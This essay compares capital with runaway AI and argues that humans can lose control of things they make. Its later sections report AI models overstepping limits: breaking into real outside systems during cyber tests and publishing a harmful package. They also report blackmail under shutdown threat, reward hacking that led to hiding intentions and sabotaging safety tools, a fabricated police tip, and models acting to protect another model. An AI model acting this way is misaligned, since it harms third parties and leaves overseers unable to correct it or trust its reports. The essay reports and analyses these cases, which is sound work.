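The claim that capital constrains people has the strongest support, because writers who disagree about nearly everything else accept it. Pettit would not call the constraint domination, but he would accept that the potters could not shorten their hours alone.

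A thermostat behaves as if it had a goal because it keeps a room at 20 degrees whether someone opens a window or lights a fire. Capital partly behaves the same way. When the Factory Acts stopped firms from seeking a larger surplus through longer hours, firms sought it by buying better machines.

But this describes what each firm did, and the firms together did not behave as if they shared a goal. Both kettle-makers pursued profit and ended up with less of it per kettle. Anything steering the whole trade towards profit would have stopped them. Instead, the trade moved towards cheaper kettles, which perhaps only the customers wanted. So it is more accurate to say that firms behave as if they had the goal of profit, and that competition among them has a direction, than to say that capital as a whole has a single goal.

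The claim that capital is an agent has the least support. A company comes closer, because its board can weigh reasons, make a decision and answer for it in court. It meets the republicans' test of being a group organised well enough to act together. Capital as a whole has no board, and nobody can sue it. Arthur and Postone can still call it a subject, but only if "subject" can mean something that cannot consider reasons or change its mind.

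Step 2 of the argument from social origin holds that a thing people make and maintain has no power over them except the power of other people. To reject this as a general rule, it is enough that capital constrains people in ways no person or group controls. But capital is an example of a human product with aims of its own only if it is an agent in more than Hegel's sense, and Marx attributed consciousness and will to the capitalist rather than to capital.

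## The claim that fear of runaway AI is really fear of capitalism

Several writers have noticed that capital closely resembles the machines in stories about runaway AI, because both pursue one goal without limit, whatever harm it does. They conclude that people who fear such machines are really afraid of capitalism, or ought to be. The comparison reveals a good deal about companies, but it cannot show that AI is safe. For writers who take their theory from Marx, it also undermines the argument from social origin.

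### Chiang's strawberry fields

In 2017 Elon Musk described an imaginary AI whose only task is to pick strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more, it might destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, suggested that technologists believe this story because they already know organisations that behave this way. Start-ups aim to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly. Chiang argued that when people in Silicon Valley try to imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

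Chiang used to find it odd that these imaginary machines could solve problems no human could, yet lacked what he calls insight, the ability to stop and ask whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then he realised corporations lack it too, although the people who run them presumably have it. Capitalism does not reward those people for using it, and teaches them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides.

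This is close to Marx's view of the owner as capital personified, and it makes the strawberry story easier to believe. If a company full of intelligent adults can keep doing harm without reconsidering, intelligence does not guarantee insight. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a similar point in his 2018 reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He argued that Facebook's staff know people enjoy seeing their friends offline, so in a sense Facebook knows it too, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A future AI might know what people value and be just as indifferent.

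Alexander's main objection is that a dangerous AI is not impossible just because companies behave like one. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, because both release energy by fusing atomic nuclei, but nobody would conclude from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

The objection also works in the other direction. The existence of ruthless companies does not show that a ruthless AI is coming, just as the sun does not show that engineers will succeed in building a fusion plant. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to forecast what computers will do. That forecast needs a reason to expect computers to resemble companies in the relevant ways.

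Chiang also explains the fear psychologically, saying that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expect an AI to stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves. Alexander distrusts this kind of explanation. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children and decide that she must unconsciously hate them herself. They later learn that the husband is abusing the children. Even if the therapists had correctly explained why she suspected him, they would not have learned from that what he was doing.

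Alexander adds that the worry did not begin in Silicon Valley. He traces it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. This history weakens Chiang's explanation, which depends on the habits of those billionaires. It would be weaker evidence against a broader theory that the fear comes from living under capitalism, since people in Oxford also live under capitalism.

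Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was using AI as a way to write about capitalism. They were largely right. Most of the essay is about monopoly and weak regulation, and Chiang could be right about both whatever computers turn out to do. But he also says that the fears, though probably genuine, are a reflection of technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and not of a real threat. To show that the threat is unreal, he would need arguments about AI.

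Chiang gives two arguments. One is that people define superintelligence so poorly that they can imagine it taking almost any form. If so, nobody can be confident that it would be dangerous or that it would be harmless. The other concerns AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Chiang notes that its methods were no use for physical tasks such as making scrambled eggs. That was a point about the AI of 2017, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did not need physical skills to do it.

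The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises a later *New Yorker* article in which Chiang disputed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", where programs design better and better versions of themselves. This is a more promising way to argue against the fear, because whether programs can improve themselves without end does not depend on any comparison between programs and companies.

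### A will that belongs to nobody

In *Why We Fear AI* (2025), cognitive scientist Hagen Blix and industry computer scientist Ingeborg Glimmer take up Chiang's remark in an interview that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use technology against people. Their theory is much closer to Marx's than Chiang's is.

Blix and Glimmer's first chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the oil industry, where people operate every well and refinery, yet nobody seems able to stop them. They compare this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who brings brooms to life to fetch water and then cannot stop them. Boards of directors decide how much oil to pump, but a chief executive who makes less profit than expected soon loses the job to someone who will make more. The will behind the drilling is therefore "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's".

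Blix and Glimmer say that machines gain a "relative autonomy" from their role as assets that have to yield a profit. They do not think that an oil well, for example, has a will by nature. The technology makes it possible to extract oil, but the well has to extract it because it is capital.

People find it hard to imagine a will that belongs to no one, and a chatbot seems to be someone it could belong to. Blix and Glimmer borrow a point from the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who argued that readers cannot help imagining that someone meant the words they are reading, even when a program assembled them. People therefore easily credit a talking machine with the will they already feel in the economy. Blix and Glimmer find this confusion in the story of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips. In the story, the cause is the machine's intelligence, although corporate boards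 already demand endless production.

Fear of capitalism is a plausible explanation for why stories about runaway AI appeal to people, but it doesn't settle whether the danger they describe is real.

On their web page for the book, Blix and Glimmer say that fears about AI "are actually about capitalism". In the chapter, they more cautiously present a "suspicion" that speculations about superintelligent AI are often really about AI as capital. The cautious version is easier to defend because it allows that some of the speculation may be about computers.

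Villarreal (2025), another Marxist, complains in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* that Blix and Glimmer's book never seriously addresses the arguments of people who warn about runaway AI, although they have produced many essays and videos. Villarreal says the movement began among socially isolated teenagers on internet forums such as LessWrong, not among ambitious Silicon Valley professionals.

Blix and Glimmer attribute much of the fear of runaway AI to class. In their view, people near the top of a workplace hierarchy dread being treated like those at the bottom. Their example is an Amazon warehouse, where the company found it easier to automate the surveillance of workers who shelve goods than to automate the shelving. They think the surveillance software is more frightening than automated shelving would be, because the software does a supervisor's job.

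Villarreal doubts that surveillance software frightens people more than walking robots do, and points to the anxious comments under videos of the robots. Online comments are poor evidence, but so far the claim itself has little more than plausibility to support it. Villarreal suggests that people fear general abilities that anyone could use for any purpose. If so, the fear is at least partly about what the machines can do.

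Villarreal also rejects the idea that capitalists merely carry out capital's demands. He argues that since about 1979 owners have preserved their own position by investing less in industry than the logic of capital requires, but that they can do this only if they do not compete too much with one another. The same exception would let two kettle-makers agree not to buy a new machine. It limits the pressure on owners but does not show that the pressure is imaginary. Villarreal accepts that wherever firms produce goods for sale, they will try to cut costs. He wants the left to also study AI's own "autonomous logic", and Marx's theory of capital does not rule that out.

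### Hidden workers and hidden masters

Some critics say that AI seems to act by itself only because the people behind it are out of sight. *Mind Control Without Controller* (Degen, 2026) describes AI as a "quasi-object" that people turn into a fetish. Degen thinks it seems like an independent, half-conscious creature because nobody can see the work that went into it, much as nobody sees the producers behind a commodity's value. For example, translation software draws on texts that its developers collected from millions of human translators without telling or paying them.

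Other workers earn very little preparing training data through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon platform. Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside.

The comparison with the chess machine is fair about unrecognised work but misleading about control. The person inside the machine chose every move, whereas a translator whose work helped to train a program does not choose what it writes, and may have died before anyone built it. Identifying the hidden workers shows who deserves credit and payment, but not that anyone is directing the system now.

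Critics can also look for the hidden masters of AI. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that behind modernisation there are always modernisers, and behind industrialisation, industrialists. Marx sometimes described factory machinery as a monster, but he also wrote about the master who owned it and used it to accumulate capital. Such people are easy to find behind AI. Governments publish national AI strategies, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs Neom, a vast development whose planners want algorithms and robots to run the services. On this view, humanity's loss of control over AI is a myth, because a small minority controls it, as it always has.

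This is a useful correction to careless talk of what "we" have decided about AI. But the examples show only that some people choose what to build, where and how fast, not that they control the result. An identifiable person can start a process that nobody then controls. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released rabbits on his Australian estate, and within decades rabbits had overrun much of the country. Winner, too, wrote of societies adrift among technological consequences that nobody had intended.

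The decisions are also less free than they look. Chinese technology companies compete in a ruthless market and must keep innovating to survive. Their managers consciously decide to develop AI quickly, just as the second kettle-maker consciously decided to buy the machine.

### Why human origin does not guarantee control

Degen follows Marx in calling capital an automatic subject. He says that value ultimately comes from human agency, but that workers and capitalists both have to follow its logic. Nobody planned this or is in charge of it, which explains his title. Blix and Glimmer agree that no chief executive is free to want anything other than profit.

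1. Capital consists entirely of what people do.
2. Capital constrains people in ways that no person or group controls.
3. So something that consists entirely of what people do can constrain people in ways that no person or group controls.
4. So the fact that people make and maintain AI does not show that AI cannot constrain people in such ways.

The argument from social origin depends on the general rule that the only power a human product has over people is the power of other people. Line 3 contradicts that rule, so anyone who accepts the Marxist account of capital has to give up both the rule and the argument.

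These critics gain nothing by replying that Marx may have been wrong about capital, because they use his theory to explain the fear of runaway AI. If he was right, people made capital but do not control it, so the critics cannot infer that people will control AI because they made it. Readers who reject Marx can draw the same conclusion from the market that ruined the hand-loom weavers, which people also made but did not control.

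Degen argues explicitly against the belief that AI is becoming conscious. He can keep rejecting that belief, but fear of losing control of AI does not depend on it. One of his examples also makes the argument from social origin hard to apply to computers. Social media companies use programs to choose which posts each person sees, and the programs favour posts that provoke strong emotions because these keep people looking at advertisements. Degen says that no human publisher deliberately manipulates the feeds, yet they steer what people believe and do. He calls this, too, mind control without a controller. So he already counts a computer system that people built and maintain as part of something that governs people without anyone directing it.

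He would add that the feeds do this on behalf of capital, and he may be right. Someone could still ask the company to change the program, but the company might lose advertising to a rival if it agreed. Pointing out that engineers wrote the program would not weaken its hold, just as discovering the gases in the air did not change the air.

A critic could avoid the conclusion by denying line 2 and holding, as Vrousalis does, that the power behind the market always belongs to a class. This position is consistent, and it suits critics who look for hidden masters. But they would have to stop describing capital as a subject that rules everyone, including owners, and explain the pressure on the Staffordshire potters, who were owners themselves.

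A critic could also reply that capital differs from AI in a relevant way. Nearly everyone has to buy and sell in order to live, which gives capital a hold over people that no chatbot has. This difference is real, but a critic who relies on it is no longer arguing from the fact that people make AI, since people make capital too. Blix and Glimmer would have particular trouble with this reply. Firms own most of the AI systems that people worry about, and Blix and Glimmer think machines share in capital's hold over people when firms own them and need a profit from them.

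The refutation also gives only limited support to fears of AI, because capital has no mind or plan and so is not a precedent for a machine that deceives its operators.

### What the critics can keep

Most of what these writers say about companies does not depend on the argument from social origin. In 2017 Chiang was less worried about Google's AI researchers than about Google's services, which hardly any online business could do without. Blix and Glimmer point to surveillance, discrimination and the loss of people's livelihoods. Workers have also gone on strike over things their employers could already do. American screenwriters and actors struck in 2023 and won contracts that restrict how studios use AI, and American dockworkers struck the following year for limits on automation.

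In Convergence's interview *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, Blix explains why employers may want machines that do not save time. Suppose a skilled metalworker earns $30 an hour and takes an hour to cut a complicated part.

| | Time per part | Hourly wage | Labour cost per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker, old machine | 1 hour | $30 | $30 |
| Skilled worker, faster machine | half an hour | $30 | $15 |
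| Less skilled worker, machine that supplies the skill | 1 hour | $15 | $15 |

The two new machines look the same in the company's accounts, but only one supplies the metalworker's skill and so removes the reason to pay a skilled wage. Blix thinks AI is now doing this to people who work with words and images. Villarreal thinks companies more often use AI to get the same work from fewer skilled people, as in software engineering. Either way, workers have good reason to object, and would even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

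A harm that exists today does not rule out a later one, and the pursuit of profit could contribute to both. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* compares AI with corporations to argue for more concern about AI. It suggests that unplugging a dangerous AI system might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange, because the system would be so valuable. An opponent of capitalism can therefore worry about both capitalism and runaway AI.

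The critics also ask who gains from the fear. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a venture capital conference that the bad outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". Blix and Glimmer note that such a warning can work as a sales pitch, because anything that dangerous must be very powerful. It can also make discrimination or energy use seem trivial next to human survival. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

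That is a good reason to distrust a company that offers itself as humanity's protector, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Companies can profit from the fear of real dangers, as locksmiths do from the fear of burglary. Chiang saw another problem with the idea that technology companies spread the fear to distract people: Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would have had the most to gain from such a distraction, but he was fairly relaxed about AI. Blix and Glimmer also think marketing is only part of the explanation, because the stories appeal to people who have nothing to sell.

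The comparison with capital is perhaps most useful for deciding where to act. Chiang hopes that companies will reconsider their priorities, as people sometimes do. But his own claim that capitalism does not reward insight suggests that this would not be enough. The potters understood the problem with child labour and still needed an Act of Parliament. If Blix and Glimmer are right that a reluctant chief executive soon loses the job, laws and union contracts that bind every firm in an industry will usually achieve more than appeals to conscience. Someone who fears losing control of AI could support many of the same measures.

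Blix and Glimmer may not need to claim more than this. In *AI is an attack from above on wages*, Blix told Blood in the Machine that the book grew partly out of conversations about stories of AI taking over, which many other people were already debunking. He and Glimmer plainly doubt these stories, and in their introduction they call machine learning techniques useful tools and "hardly the stuff of nightmares". But their account of who has power over whom at work would still hold if some of the stories turned out to be true.

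### Postone on giving capital a face

Blix and Glimmer suspect that people who fear a superintelligent machine are imagining capitalism as a person. Postone discusses a murderous personification of capitalism in an essay on antisemitism and Nazism, which Autonomies reprints. Industry was changing Europe quickly in the late nineteenth century, and people were subject to forces they could not understand. Antisemites attributed these forces to a secret Jewish power. Postone describes a Nazi poster in which a British plutocrat and a Bolshevik commissar threaten an honest German worker, while a Jew behind them holds the strings of both.

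Postone wanted to explain why people who claimed to oppose capitalism could hate banks but admire factories. The two sides of a commodity, its usefulness and its value, seem separate in everyday life. A loaf of bread looks like just food, while money looks like value itself. People can then mistake money and finance for the whole of capitalism, and think of factories and machines as a natural continuation of the craftsman's work. Antisemites went further and identified the abstract side, value, with the Jews. Their revolt, Postone writes, left capitalism intact because it attacked the "personifications" of capitalism. Marx used that word for capitalists, who do act for capital, but Postone uses it here for people on whom antisemites forced that role.

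The power that antisemites imagined Jews to have resembles value as Marx describes it, since both are abstract, mobile and hard to locate. But the resemblance does not explain why antisemites chose the Jews. Postone explains the choice with history, including the long tradition of European antisemitism and the rapid entry of Jews into universities, journalism and other visible professions after they gained civil rights. He insists that no other group could have taken their place.

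Postone's essay on antisemitism is a poor model for fear of AI. Antisemites believed in an imaginary conspiracy, and the Nazis murdered six million Jews. People who worry about AI are asking about real machines that researchers can test, and their worry is not a hatred of any group of people. Postone does not discuss AI in the essay, and nobody seems to have applied its warning to AI in print.

A more modest lesson does apply. If a pressure comes from the way a whole market works, removing the one visible thing people blame for it may leave the pressure in place. This can happen whether people blame an algorithm or a few billionaires, although the billionaires, unlike the victims of antisemitism, do have great economic power and should answer for how they use it. If warehouse workers persuade their employer to switch off the software that sets their pace, a supervisor with a stopwatch may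 enforce the same pace. But if the software had been doing something that neither the employer nor the market required, someone would have to examine the software to find out why.

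## What carries over from capital to a single AI system

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps and chooses each action itself, such as running a command or filling in a web form. An agent that pursues its task regardless of the harm it causes looks much like capital as Marx described it. The two are much less alike in how the goal is carried out.

### Eight points of comparison

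| | Capital | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | The role of owner, which competition enforces | Training, and the instructions for the task |
| Inner representation of the goal | None for capital as a whole, though each firm has its plans and accounts | Possibly some, but researchers cannot yet read it reliably |
| Choice of means | Many firms try different methods, and the costly ones fail | One system compares options and picks one |
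| Who carries out the actions | Owners, managers, workers and customers | The model, through its own outputs |
| Speed | Months to decades | Seconds to hours |
| Planning against correction | Only by people, such as owners who evade a law | Possible in principle, and partly observed in tests |
| Need for human cooperation | At every step | For electricity, hardware and access, but not for each action |
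| What stopping it would take | Nearly everyone changing how they work and trade | Someone shutting down the computers it runs on |

Whoever runs the second kettle firm must seek a profit or the firm will close. An AI agent gets its goal partly from its instructions and partly from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. In both cases an observer can infer the goal from the behaviour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* infers a goal even for mathematics, that of discovering truths, although nobody set the field that goal.

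Such an inference does not show that anything inside the system represents the goal, since a river reaches the sea without any representation of it. Capital as a whole has no internal workings to examine beyond the plans and account books of separate firms. Researchers can measure an AI model's internal activity as it runs, but they cannot yet identify its goals with much confidence.

A bigger difference is how means are chosen. When the ten bakeries bought ovens by whim, competition favoured the cheaper method only after some owners had tried it and others had lost money. An agent can reject a method without trying it. It can also, in principle, take a step that has no immediate use in order to make something else possible later. Competition cannot plan in this way, although a mill owner can, for example by waiting until the factory inspector has left.

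Schröter (2021), in *Critical Transhumanist Aesthetics?*, calls capitalist society a kind of cybernetic system whose sole purpose is to make more money out of money. A cybernetic system steers itself by feedback. This describes a firm better than it describes the whole economy, because a firm's managers compare this month's profit with a target and change something if it falls short, while nobody does this for the economy's total profit.

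Schröter also quotes the philosopher Christian Lotz, who holds that the system of machinery is the form in which capital's relation to itself exists. On that view, an AI agent that a firm runs for profit is part of capital, not just similar to it. This may be true, but it does not explain everything such an agent does, since some of what Anthropic's models did in 2026 earned the company nothing and embarrassed it.

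Capital is much harder to stop than an AI agent. Someone can stop an agent by shutting down a computer, but there is no such switch for market prices. Critics who stress that people maintain AI have a point here, because the people who maintain it can stop it, and nobody has that power over capital. But the power helps only if they notice in time that they should use it.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

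Being able to stop something is only part of controlling it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably reach them, where the goals are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, and buying a ticket doesn't give anyone control of a lottery, because the buyer can't rely on winning.

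Control in this sense has four parts, which a heating system can illustrate.

1. **Goals.** The household can choose a temperature, and can choose another if the first proves too expensive.
2. **A working control loop.** The system measures the room, decides whether it needs heat and supplies the heat, over and over again.
3. **Enough variety of response.** The boiler can cope with a blizzard as well as a mild evening, and the thermostat checks the room more than once a year.
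4. **Aligned goals.** The parts of the system do not work against one another, as they would if the air conditioning ran while the boiler was on.

The third part comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who held that a system needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. Only the responses it will actually use count. A boiler that could heat the house in a blizzard still fails if someone has capped its output to save fuel.

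When Parliament tried to limit factory hours, it had the first part from the beginning, because it could set a limit for every mill at once. The control loop failed while owners could hide children's hours from the inspectors, and the Act of 1844 corrected how those hours were measured. Parliament's failure to fund the earliest Acts was like capping the boiler. Goals conflicted in Stockport, where Eskrigge and other mill owners sat as magistrates. By 1853 all four parts worked well enough to keep the working day within the limit.

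Control in this sense always belongs to someone and concerns a particular goal. While Eskrigge ran his illegal shifts, he, not Parliament, controlled the hours in his mill. Parliament later gained control of the hours but not of the pressure to cut costs, and owners turned to faster machines. Society therefore has only partial control over capital. Governments can control particular results of competition if they set up the means to do so, but nobody controls the overall direction of competition.

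A developer can lose control of a model in similar ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them on exercises where they must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Some of these exercises were connected to the real internet because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In four incidents, Claude models got into real systems belonging to outsiders.

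Anthropic's goal of testing its models without affecting anyone else was clear and attainable, but the company first failed at measuring whether it was meeting that goal. It did not find one of the incidents, from January 2026, until August, because an earlier search of about 141,000 records of model runs had missed some of the relevant ones. In September, Anthropic reported that it had since scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

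The company also had responses it did not use. It ran the tests without the filters it puts on models for customers, as is usual when testers want to know what a model can do. According to Anthropic, the filters for its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person involved between the model's steps.

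That leaves the fourth part, aligned goals. A boiler has no goals of its own. Anyone who knew that Eskrigge owned a mill could guess his goals, but developers have to find out what goals a trained model has.

### Who does the acting

Capital acts only through people. When a mill ran past the legal hour, an overseer kept the workers at their machines, a carter brought the cotton and a bookkeeper entered the wages. They did this mostly because they needed the pay, and any of them could have refused at the risk of losing it. A strike can therefore stop production, and a law can change what firms do by changing what people stand to gain or lose.

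A trained agent acts through its own outputs. If a model with access to a computer writes a command, the computer can carry it out. People built the computer and pay for its electricity, but the command can run without anyone agreeing to it.

What the model writes depends on dispositions that its makers did not write down. They chose the training that produced those dispositions, as with the agent that kept going to where the coin used to be. Asking about the carter's wages can explain why he turned up for work, but researchers usually have to run experiments to find out why a model did something.

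A fine deters a mill owner because he already wants money. A fine on an AI company gives the people there a reason to train and test their models better, and Tucker, Dignum and Ericson make a good case for focusing on the company's liability. But the fine does not affect the model directly, so it works only if those people know how to change the model's behaviour, and sometimes they do not.

Capital is therefore an example of rule without intention. It constrains people without a plan, and the claim that it constrains them is the best supported of the three claims about its power. But because capital acts only through people with ordinary motives, it provides no evidence about the dispositions that training gives a machine, including whether the machine will form hostile aims.

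### What models did on real systems

In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

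Anthropic's researchers tested this reasoning by restarting the run from various points and editing the evidence in front of the model. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on acting in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the same computer outputs, without the earlier history, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to identify a real system.

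Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, where the model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The company also found recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Mill owners showed a similar bias when they insisted that a ten-hour working day would ruin British industry, but they had profits to protect. The model's bias has no such simple explanation, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training.

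Two other models behaved somewhat differently. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

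These results changed Anthropic's account of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Better isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, so operational failure was one of the problems, but not the only one.

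Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers similar exercises that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Mythos 5. This time the testers deliberately provided internet access, and the filters were again off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Milder cases came from other evaluations and from Anthropic's everyday use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic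 says the cases it has found so far had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But a false witness statement about a killing could do a great deal of harm, and no one at Anthropic had wanted the model to send one.

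It is hard to estimate from these cases how often Claude misbehaves for an ordinary customer. Only four incidents turned up in 481 million records, but most of those runs did not involve a live internet connection and an instruction to break into something. The much higher rate, nine runs in 43, comes from runs in which testers had told the model to attack a network and had switched off its filters.

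In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The company has an interest in that finding, and it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate. If the finding holds, the incidents are evidence of misalignment without hostility, since each model kept trying to solve the exercise people had given it. Even without hostility, the models' actions affected the owners of the security company's database.

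### How far alignment training carries over

Developers try to give models better dispositions through alignment training, which rewards or demonstrates the conduct they want. This training cannot include every situation a model will meet, so its success depends a good deal on whether its effects carry over to other situations.

In a 2025 test set in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that it would be shut down, and in one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 per cent of the scenarios tested, and comparable behaviour in other companies' models. The testers designed these scenarios to put the model under pressure, so the figure does not show how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

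Nobody had trained the model to blackmail people. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Chiang thought that stories about evil AI were really about capitalism. He could be right about the people who told them, but the stories could still have affected how a real model behaves.

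Anthropic says that it has removed this behaviour from newer models. The method matters more than the score, because a developer can train a model to pass a particular test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several methods on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits. After a model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in one set of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although giving advice is a very different task from acting as an agent. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories in which AI systems behave well, also helped.

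The September assessment gives some further support. Extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test held out of training. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

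Jack Lindsey, however, wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training can carry over a long way, but not that most do, so the two accounts are compatible. Lindsey's observation means that a developer cannot assume a model will behave well in a new situation because it behaved well in old ones. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5.

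Bad behaviour can carry over as well. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real programming tasks. The model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The paper traces this behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its reward without doing what the task was meant to require. In other tests, Anthropic observed models acting against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

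These experiments come closer to showing hostile aims than the incidents on real systems do. Researchers arranged the conditions, so the experiments show what training can produce, not what it usually produces. Still, an argument that an AI system could turn against its operators should start from this kind of evidence, to which Marx's account of capital adds nothing.

### Whether losing control requires a subject

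Žižek (2026) argues that AI is not a subject in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*. He follows the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, for whom a person becomes a subject by trying and failing to express themselves fully in words, and by wondering what other people really want from them. A user may wonder what a chatbot really knows, but Žižek quotes the philosopher Alenka Zupančič, who doubts that the chatbot wonders what the user wants beyond what they have typed. Žižek describes an AI agent as "knowledge without a knower" and attributes to it a drive that belongs to no subject.

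No experiment could easily settle this. A chatbot can produce the sentence "What do you really want from me?", but Žižek would presumably count it as just another output. He does not base his conclusion on what AI systems can do, so his theory is of little help in predicting their behavior.

Žižek also rejects a remedy that many readers of Marx would find natural. On their view, AI is the product of countless people's work and seems to rule people only because they have not recognised it as their own. Once they do, they can take control of it. Žižek thinks this misreads Hegel, because it assumes that people were complete subjects before they lost control of what they had made. One can also doubt the remedy without relying on Hegel, since Anthropic's staff knew that they had made Mythos 5, and knowing this did not in itself give them control of it.

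Žižek does not find it reassuring either that AI is not a subject. He concludes that AI could in principle keep reproducing itself without people, though he does not explain how, and earlier in the same talk he says that the machines would fall apart if people disappeared. But he clearly sees no contradiction between AI not being a subject and AI escaping human control.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, think that a future AI might become a subject. They set six conditions. It would have to:

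- act for reasons
- treat others as having beliefs and intentions
- be able to examine itself
- think independently and develop norms of its own
- remain the same individual over time
- know its own mental states directly, without having to infer them from evidence

They propose that people gradually reduce their control over such a system, as parents do with a child, and eventually negotiate with it. They fear that permanent control might provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

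Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge that nobody can check the last condition from outside. They suggest looking for behavioural signs, such as consistent cooperation in varied situations. The Mythos 5 investigation suggests that a system's own account would be hard to rely on. When researchers asked the model about the incident, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This makes it risky to give a system more freedom based on what it says about itself. It does not prove that the model lacks a point of view, since people also rationalise what they have done.

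People could lose control of an AI system whether or not it is a subject, though the question matters for what they might owe it and perhaps for whether they could bargain with it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats a company as something that can set goals without being conscious, and treats an AI system the same way if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. Capital may even fit Hegel's bare sense of "subject" better than an AI agent whose activity ends with its task, but the agent can more plausibly be said to have a plan.

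People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. A court flooded with fake evidence made with AI may no longer be able to reach reliable verdicts, even though the programs that made the evidence do not control the court. Much simpler software can have a similar effect. Two booksellers on Amazon once used automatic pricing systems that responded to each other until the price of a book rose above $23 million. Both sellers presumably wanted to sell the book, but neither could at that price.

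## How competition could hand decisions to AI

A bookseller who notices that pricing software has listed a book at $23 million can switch the software off and lose nothing. Switching it off is harder for a firm whose rivals use similar software and would take its customers the same day. The parallel between capital and AI is closest here, because people could lose control of decisions through competitive pressure alone, without any AI system having to seize it.

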